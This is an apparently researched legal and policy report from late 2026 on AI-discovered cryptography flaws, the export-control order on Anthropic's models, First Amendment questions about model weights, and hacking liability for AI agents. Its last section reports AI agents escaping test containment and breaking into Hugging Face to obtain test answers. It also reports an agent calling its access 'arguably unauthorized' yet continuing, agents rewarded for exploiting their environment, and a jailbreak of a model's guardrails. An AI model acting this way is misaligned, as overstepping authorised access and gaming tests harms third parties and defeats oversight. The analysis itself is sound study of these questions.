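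AI companies, or others using their models, would search important software for flaws. Software companies would write the fixes, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, would install them. The government would try to prevent duplicate searches and tell participants which fixes mattered most. MeriTalk reported that Gold Eagle was preparing in October to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them.

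Taking part in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and a developer that keeps its findings to itself breaks no rule of the programme. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Companies that do join may take on obligations, but the announcement did not describe any. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists what was still unknown in late July, including who would participate, how long findings would stay inside the group, and whether a software company could warn customers outside it. How long findings stay secret matters most to non-members. A small hospital outside the group may learn later than a large member bank about a flaw in software they both use.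 Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that experts thought the government's promises overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to repair first.

### The cryptography findings

The custom works poorly for weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Thousands of products may rely on the same method, so there is no single maintainer to notify. If the mathematics is at fault, users have to replace the method, which takes years. The federal government's deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, is 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

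Disclosing a flaw is easier when nobody depends on the flawed method yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and reported that the work affected no system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US standards competition the next day.

Anthropic privately shared theoretical results on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards before publishing them on November 30. According to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a technology executive who said he had been briefed posted a scrambled version of a paper's title on November 29, and someone had unscrambled it by the next morning. The leak did little harm because the method was far too slow to threaten real systems.

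The government was worried about different findings, whose details remain secret. OpenAI and Anthropic said in their joint statement of December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

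AI developers may have told officials about a capability as well as particular flaws, though no federal statute required them to. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that progress was much faster than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

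On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber director urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the government's account that AI companies had come forward to "responsibly disclose" discoveries. News then emerged that the NSA had earlier asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the companies were to do such work only in tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency, which would be less than a complete halt.

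It is unclear whether the companies complied with the request. Their statement does not mention it or announce a pause. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean that testing continues. The statement describes such tests in the present tense, but a small team working with the NSA could be running them. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

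### What legal force the request had

On the public evidence, companies apparently had no legal duty to comply with the request. By early December, neither the government nor the companies had cited a statute, order or contract that required compliance. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive systems, but it has no general power to direct private research. Its role in testing frontier models under Executive Order 14409 depends on developers' consent.

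That conclusion could change if the companies' testing agreements with the government, which are largely secret, contain relevant promises. It could also change if officials gave company staff classified information in return, because those staff could not freely disclose it. The government also has some compulsory powers over publication, but it is not known to have used them here.

A request from the NSA can still be hard to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He does not say what legal power, if any, the administration used. Companies that want government contracts, or a friendly White House while Congress is writing AI laws, have reasons to cooperate even if no law requires it. The NSA made a similar request in the early 1980s, when it asked academics to submit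 cryptography papers for review before publication. That scheme was voluntary, and some researchers took part.

The distinction between a request and an order could matter in Europe. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, which lets them redact the test results they give the AI Office only where national security law requires it. If either company releases a model that found the weaknesses in Europe, an informal request from the NSA would probably not justify omitting the relevant results. The company might still be able to describe the model's ability without giving the method.

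### Caution in publishing and caution in research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, published the best-known objection to a pause on December 4. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of anything that threatens systems in use, particularly when defenders need time. But she distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so fewer attempts would mean less reliable methods. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the essay discloses.)

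Her second point has some support. Two rival companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that a third could too, and that company might not tell the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her argument in their joint statement.

Her argument does not fully answer the officials' concern, which VandeHei describes as a fear that China could steal the work. Once a company makes a discovery and records it on its servers, it can be stolen. Better security and a smaller team would reduce that risk without stopping the research, so the narrower version of the NSA's request fits her position better than a complete pause. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

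They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards may hinder the open scrutiny Goldwasser wants, because an independent cryptographer testing a method asks a model much the same questions as an attacker. Hugging Face had a similar problem with commercial models' filters in July.

Withholding the method harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because they already know the remedy is to move to the post-quantum standards. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Neither company has said whether or when it will publish the details, and no US law sets a date.

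## Can a government stop a developer from publishing or releasing a capability?

The US government can stop some releases. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The government would find it harder to stop a developer from publishing a research paper or putting a model's weights online, because export rules generally exempt published information and the First Amendment makes prior restraints (orders that forbid publication in advance) very difficult to justify.

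### The order to Anthropic

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share underlying technology, but Fable has extra guardrails meant to make it suitable for the public. Anthropic released Fable on June 9. On the afternoon of June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model or give any foreign national access, even an Anthropic employee in California. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, News Times (2026) reported. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models worldwide.

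Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the government's side in public remarks quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's guardrails, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

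Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. This argument is persuasive if the jailbreak was as minor as the company said, but the letter contained no findings that an outsider could check.

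On June 26, Commerce let selected partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic agreed to look harder for security risks, work with officials on security protocols for future models, and notify the government of malicious activity involving its models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic has therefore accepted a kind of federal reporting duty that Congress has not enacted, though it covers misuse, not capabilities found in tests.

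Officials also got a developer to restrict a release without issuing an order. At the White House's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI objected to making this the normal process, but it had good reason to agree to the request because officials had just shut down a competitor's models.

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it uses a transparent process set by statute. The European Commission has this power, but Congress has not given it to any American agency, so the Commerce Department used export law instead.

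### When is access to a model an export?

The Export Administration Regulations mainly cover goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. Exporting includes releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, as well as sending an item abroad. Such a release is a "deemed export" to the person's home country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A developer in San Francisco that gave a copy of controlled weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa would be exporting them to India.

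Commerce usually imposes export controls through general rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which creates a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the legal grounds for these controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

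Neither the regulation nor the Act's provision fits the order well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a Canadian paralegal and a Chinese intelligence officer. The Act's provision covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review took place and that none was required.

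Using a model remotely may not be an export at all. A customer types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is not a "release" of technology, because Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count, since it does not reveal the technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, apparently because the lawmakers who voted for it thought Commerce lacked the power to do so. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

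Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to a transfer, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. But the rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay questions why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot session a controlled release when the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make object code one.

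Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. A model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain hacking software. But this argument would justify controls on particular answers, whereas the order covered two whole models.

Legion LegalTech, a startup with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The next challenger may also have trouble getting a ruling. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a company would have to show that officials went beyond their legal powers or violated the Constitution.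 The government could also try to end the case by lifting the order.

### Why published weights are different

The export rules do not apply to unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exemption. The exemption seems a poor fit for Fable, because the public received the model's answers but not its software. It fits open weights well. Once a developer posts weights for anyone to download, these rules generally let people abroad copy them, including people in China.

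The Biden administration kept this distinction in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule put model weights on the export-control list for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and left open weights uncontrolled. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic a year later, Commerce had no rule in operation specific to weights. Mayer Brown suggests Commerce could still create one quickly using a temporary category for newly controlled items.

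Developers of open models should not rely too heavily on the exemption, because Commerce wrote it and can narrow it. In 2020 Commerce narrowed it to exclude certain gun files that are ready for a 3D printer, so those files stay under export control even when someone posts them online. It could try to do the same for model weights without going to Congress.

The exemption also does not yet cover weights on a company's private servers, because they are unpublished. Officials might therefore send a letter forbidding the upload that would make them exempt. The company would argue that the exemption exists to allow such uploads. No court has decided the question for AI models.

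Lau and colleagues reported that more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the administration in July to preserve access to open-weight models. Anthropic did not join them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Congress could restrict open release through a law that doesn't mention it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle or shut them down. Developers can't do that to copies that others have downloaded, so the bill might rule out publishing the weights of any model it covers, unless it includes an exception.

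### Secrecy laws and the hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the US government used a secrecy statute to persuade a court to block a dangerous technical article. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently.

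In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren forbade a magazine to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb while the case continued. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought the bomb article was different because it contained technical information rather than history, and because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. He conceded that it was not a do-it-yourself guide but believed it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The magazine appealed, but before the appeals court could rule, a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. The article appeared that November.

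The Atomic Energy Act could apply directly to a model that revealed how to design a nuclear weapon. No comparable statute makes information about pathogens or hacking secret. Officials also cannot classify a company's discovery unless the government owns, produces or controls the information. The Invention Secrecy Act lets them order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but only if the inventor has applied for a patent. These gaps may help explain why the National Security Agency requested a pause in cryptography research rather than ordering one.

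Suppose the developer whose model helps novices make a pathogen wants to publish a paper about it. The government would have almost no chance of suppressing the finding alone. If the paper included complete working instructions, the case would be closer, but the government would have to prove direct and immediate harm without the kind of statute that Warren relied on. It might have a better chance of stopping the release of the model, because a court might not regard it as speech.

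### Encryption code and 3D-printed guns

In the 1990s the U.S. government required a licence to publish encryption software online because it treated publication as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to post the source code of his own encryption method, sued. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely and to test one another's work. It also objected that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and did not ensure prompt court review. The dissenting judge compared encryption code to a tool because its ultimate purpose is to scramble messages.

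Developers cannot treat *Bernstein* as binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, which made a rehearing pointless. Other appeals courts have since ruled on code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does matters only in deciding how far the government may regulate it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban targeted what the program did.

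The Third Circuit took a narrower view in February 2026. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making firearms with a 3D printer, and New Jersey had made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who have no manufacturer's licence. The court held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code (opinion reprinted in Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). To decide whether code is expressive, judges must look at its technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. The company lost because its complaint barely explained its files, so the court never decided whether gun files are speech.

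Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to adopt the Sixth Circuit's approach. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of early December, the Court had not decided whether to hear the case.

California and the city of San Francisco sued the Gatalog Foundation, a Florida company, and its associates under a similar law on February 6, 2026, seeking a permanent injunction and civil penalties. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the defendants offer files for more than 150 firearms and illegal accessories to anyone with an internet connection. To show that the files work, state investigators downloaded one from San Francisco, printed the frame of a Glock-style handgun in about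 seven and a half hours, and assembled a working gun in another hour with parts available in shops. The complaint also cites the instructions supplied with the files, including printer settings and a shopping list.

CTRLPew, one of the defendants, responded within days by suing California's attorney general in a federal court in Florida, arguing that the files and guides are expressive works, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). On February 27 the court denied temporary relief without making a final ruling on whether the files are speech. It found the Third Circuit's approach persuasive and decided that CTRLPew had not supplied enough facts about its code.

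### Are model weights speech?

Weights are harder to call speech than any of this code, because nobody can tell what a model has learned by reading its billions of numbers. A cryptographer could read Bernstein's program, and a hobbyist can open many gun files and view the part on a screen, but researchers who study weights mostly run the model and measure what happens inside it. In this respect weights are like object code, and courts have not agreed on whether object code is protected speech. The *Bernstein* court left the question open, while the *Corley* court presumed that even object code is protected when one programmer shares it with another.

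A developer could argue that publishing weights is how AI researchers share a result. Others download the weights to look for flaws, test the developer's claims and build on the work, which they cannot do properly from a paper. The developer could add that a general-purpose model mostly produces text, pictures and code, so a ban would block a great deal of lawful expression to prevent a small amount of dangerous advice. Forbidding a release because the model might tell people how to grow a pathogen would restrict information because of its content, and courts normally apply their strictest test to such restrictions. Commerce also has to treat weights as a form of information to control them as "technology" under export law, so it would be awkward for the government to argue in court that they communicate nothing.

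The government's best answer is that weights function as part of a machine. Once someone loads them onto a computer, an agent running on them can break into a server without informing or persuading anyone, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The Third Circuit observed that laws against distributing ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. It also rejected the idea that everything containing information is speech, and compared code to navigational charts, which courts have treated as products. A ban on releasing weights would leave the developer free to publish its paper, its test scores and its opinions about the ban. Nobody can recall weights once they are released, so punishing the developer afterwards would not undo the harm.

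The government's argument seems stronger for hacking than for biology, because a hacking agent acts directly on other machines. A model that explains how to make a pathogen does harm only if a person follows the explanation, which makes it much more like a book.

A court could avoid choosing between these positions by following *Junger* and *Corley* and applying intermediate scrutiny. The government would then have to show that its restriction served an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A statute might survive if it covered only models with a demonstrated and severe capability, required officials to give evidence, and guaranteed a quick decision by a judge. A letter like Lutnick's, which gave no reasons and set no deadline for deciding on a licence, would be much harder to defend if Commerce used it to stop a developer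 from publishing weights.

The outcome may also depend on where someone sues. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Legion filed its case in Washington, D.C. The appeals court there remarked in 2022 that writing code is protected speech, but the government had conceded that point.

Even a lawful order might achieve little if equivalent weights are already available elsewhere. An order to an American company would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a comparable model, and judges applying intermediate scrutiny would ask whether the restriction reduced the danger. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable when it said that other public models could find the same flaws. The government's case would be strongest for a capability that no published model yet has, but the leading open models are only months behind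 the closed ones.

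## Is a developer guilty of hacking when its AI agent breaks in?

Under US federal law as of early December 2026, a developer is probably not guilty of hacking when its AI agent breaks into another organisation's computer, unless someone at the company intended the break-in or, perhaps, knew about it and let the agent continue. Most of the offences that could apply under the main hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, require intentional access. No public information about the 2026 incidents shows that anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Google intended a break-in. No court has applied the Act to an agent that broke in without instructions, and lawyers disagree about whether a company's recklessness could be enough to make it guilty.

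### What the Act punishes

The Act is section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Four of the offences in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* matter most here.

| Offence | Conduct | Mental state for the access | Mental state for the damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
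| (a)(5)(A) | Transmitting a program, code or command and so causing damage | No access needed, but the transmission must be knowing | Intent | 10 years if a listed harm results, otherwise usually 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and so causing damage | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years if a listed harm results, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Accessing a protected computer without authorisation and so causing damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

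Nearly every computer on the internet is a "protected computer", including many outside the United States. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so copying a file is not damage in itself. The listed harms include losses of at least $5,000 in a year, physical injury, a threat to public health or safety, and damage to ten or more protected computers in a year. The aggravated cases under (a)(2) include hacking for commercial advantage and taking information worth more than $5,000.

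Of the four offences, only (a)(5)(A) does not require intentional access. It is still of little use against a careless developer, because the damage must be intentional.

### Ballard Spahr's recklessness argument

In *AI Gone Rogue* (August 2026), Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, propose a theory under which a developer could be guilty without planning to attack anyone. They rely on (a)(5)(B), which they describe as having a built-in recklessness standard. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, told very capable models to exploit software flaws, and left them a restricted connection to the outside world. The lawyers suggest a prosecutor could call this reckless disregard of a known risk.

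The evidence of recklessness has since become stronger. Besides the warnings staff had from May onwards, OpenAI disclosed in a late-August technical report that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

But the argument does not fit the wording of the offence, which applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage". The damage can be reckless, but the access must be intentional. The offence therefore covers a hacker who deliberately enters a hospital's network and carelessly crashes it, but on the natural reading it does not cover a company that carelessly lets an agent into the same network, because the company never intended the access.

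Cohen and colleagues cite two cases, neither of which solves the problem. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim that Porsche had caused damage by sending a remote software update to a customer's car. Porsche intended to send the update but not to cause the damage.

The other case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), is more useful to a prosecutor. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that exploited security flaws and guessed passwords to copy itself between computers. He wanted it to spread without attracting attention, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that the government had to prove he intended unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage.

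*Morris* therefore shows that a person can be guilty of break-ins by a program that chooses its own targets, even if he could not have named any of them. A company that told an agent to break into any vulnerable servers it could find on the internet would be in much the same position as Morris. OpenAI's position was different because it had tried, however badly, to keep its agents away from other people's computers.

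Ballard Spahr advises developers to record every decision to reduce safeguards, with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. Such a record could rebut a claim of recklessness, but it could also support one if it showed that staff had expected an escape and went ahead without improving the containment.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Apart from intent, the elements of a hacking offence are fairly easy to find in the July attack on Hugging Face. The company's servers were protected computers, and the agents had no permission to enter them. The agents obtained information, including credentials and private code. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they also obtained five customer datasets. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* says Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised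 machines, replace its secrets and hire forensic specialists. Those costs almost certainly exceeded $5,000. A prosecutor would still have to show that the agents impaired some system or data, since running a command on a server does not necessarily damage it.

The remaining question is who intended the access. The legal news site argues that the models were plainly trying to get into Hugging Face, and cites scholars who would judge intent by how a system functions rather than by whether it has a mind. But it concludes that the people running OpenAI have a very good defence. They did not tell the models to attack Hugging Face, they meant to contain the models, and turning off safeguards is the standard way to measure hacking ability.

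Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the break-in as a crime at a Senate hearing on September 30. He said that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents, they would read like an indictment containing the defendant's own confession (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). The comparison is effective because the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same either way. But it also adds the element missing from the actual case, a human who knew what he was doing. Ohm himself told the senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

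Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it is now written. The department's charging policy also weighs against a charge, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not connect the attack to its own tests until July 20, a week after the agents' activity at Hugging Face had ended.

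Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being substantially certain the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. This is a strict definition of recklessness, since substantial certainty is closer to knowledge.

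### Does a second incident change the answer?

A developer that ran the same kind of test today could not call an escape unprecedented. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, argues in Johnson's article that only the first company could say it did not know its models might do this. He thinks that after several incidents, another incident should count as at least "knowing".

The argument works better for civil claims, where much depends on whether harm was foreseeable, than for a crime of intentional access. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the (a)(2) offence in 1986, and the Senate report explained that conduct is intentional when it is the person's "conscious objective". A developer does not meet that definition merely by knowing that agents sometimes escape.

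Still, juries usually have to infer intent from circumstances, and knowledge is often the best evidence of it. If an agent broke into a stranger's server in nearly every run of a test, and the company kept running the test because the results were useful, a jury might not believe that the break-ins were accidental. OpenAI's conduct before July looks more like a failure to understand the warnings than a decision to keep running tests it knew would lead to break-ins.

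A company might be at greater risk of a hacking charge if its staff watched an intrusion and did nothing. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that on September 20 an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The allegation is unproven, and using a chatbot is not necessarily hacking. But if an agent were inside another company's server during those two hours, a prosecutor would want to know whether any employee had seen the alert and decided to let the run continue. If one had, the company could no longer say that none of its staff knew, though the charge would still be difficult because the employee did not start the intrusion.

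### How a company acquires a guilty mind

The Act's definition of a "person" includes a corporation. A corporation has no mind apart from those of its staff, so American federal courts attribute an employee's acts and mental state to the employer. The Supreme Court accepted this in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), in which a railway's managers had paid illegal rebates. For the company to be liable, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. A prosecutor does not have to show that senior management approved, and a company can be guilty even if the employee broke its rules.

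What a few OpenAI engineers saw in May therefore probably counts as the company's knowledge, if noticing such things was part of their job. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court went further and let a jury add together facts that different employees knew separately. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty intention by combining what different employees knew. Even when combined, the engineers' knowledge that agents were reaching the internet does not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face.

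The case against OpenAI would be much easier to make if an AI agent counted as an employee. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its logged reasoning but took part anyway, and the agents were trying to pass a test the company had set. Anthropic could also face liability, because Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and continued.

Courts have not gone that far. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) considers this bad for companies because they cannot blame a tool for acting on its own. That is right about the act, but a tool has no guilty mind to attribute to its owner. For example, the owner of a parked car that rolls through a shop window may have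 to pay for the damage, but he has not intentionally entered the shop.

The same reasoning applies when someone uses an unwitting person to commit a crime. A thief who tricks a courier into collecting a stolen parcel is guilty because the thief intended the crime. A prosecutor could use this doctrine against a person who directed an agent to break in, but no one at OpenAI seems to have done that.

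A company could face prosecution if its human testers broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, while the risk is much lower if it gives the same work to an AI agent. This gap widens as companies hand more work to agents. But if courts treated agents as employees, a company could be guilty of a serious crime for behaviour that none of its staff wanted or could reasonably have prevented. Treating agents this way would also be a large change for judges to make without Congress.

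### Whose access is it?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns the other question, whether an agent's access legally counts as access by the company that supplies it. Perplexity's agent can shop on Amazon through a customer's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and tried to block the agent. International Center for Law & Economics' *Wargames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* reports that Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated both the federal Act and California's hacking law, and granted a preliminary injunction. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, reports that the Ninth Circuit put the injunction on hold pending the appeal and heard argument in June.

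Perplexity's best argument is that the access belongs to the customer, who is allowed to use the account and has asked software to help. OpenAI could not make that argument, because no Hugging Face customer had sent OpenAI's agents. Chesney's preliminary finding suggests that a court might regard an agent's access as the developer's own. It would not settle the question of intent, because Perplexity kept going after Amazon's letter and deliberately evaded the blocks, so its intent could be judged from the company's own actions rather than its software's.

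### What the authorities have done

By early December 2026, no prosecutor had publicly announced a hacking charge against an AI developer over that year's break-ins.

Executive Order 14409, issued a month before the Hugging Face attack, directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing the Act against anyone who uses AI to illegally access or damage a computer. The order cannot change the elements of a crime. Its example is employing agents to take data that someone later uses for an unlawful purpose, which differs from the Hugging Face attack, where the agents were looking for the answers to a test.

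FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the issue was "the new frontier". Answering Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, he suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes. On the known facts, that approach would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less specific, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. The FBI had not announced an investigation when the Los Angeles Times reported these remarks in late September.

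Former prosecutors disagree. Michael Zweiback, who led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might make an example of one. Kiran Raj, a former senior official in the department, thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that the companies intended the attacks. Raj's view seems closer to the statute, because Zweiback does not explain how prosecutors would prove intentional access. But prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, and internal messages could still show that somebody knew more than the companies have disclosed.

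Delaware's Department of Justice has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a charge. California's lawsuit is civil.

### Can the victim sue under the Act?

Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue for compensation or an injunction. A victim can usually qualify to sue by showing at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the damage. The victim must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage.

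Cohen and colleagues see a civil suit under the Act as a way to recover on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability. But the victim has to prove a violation, and the violations that fit a break-in require the same intent as in a prosecution. The burden of proof is lower, but Hugging Face would still need some evidence to show that intentional access was more likely than not. The Act also bars suits for the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a claim that OpenAI built or contained its agents carelessly belongs under state negligence law.

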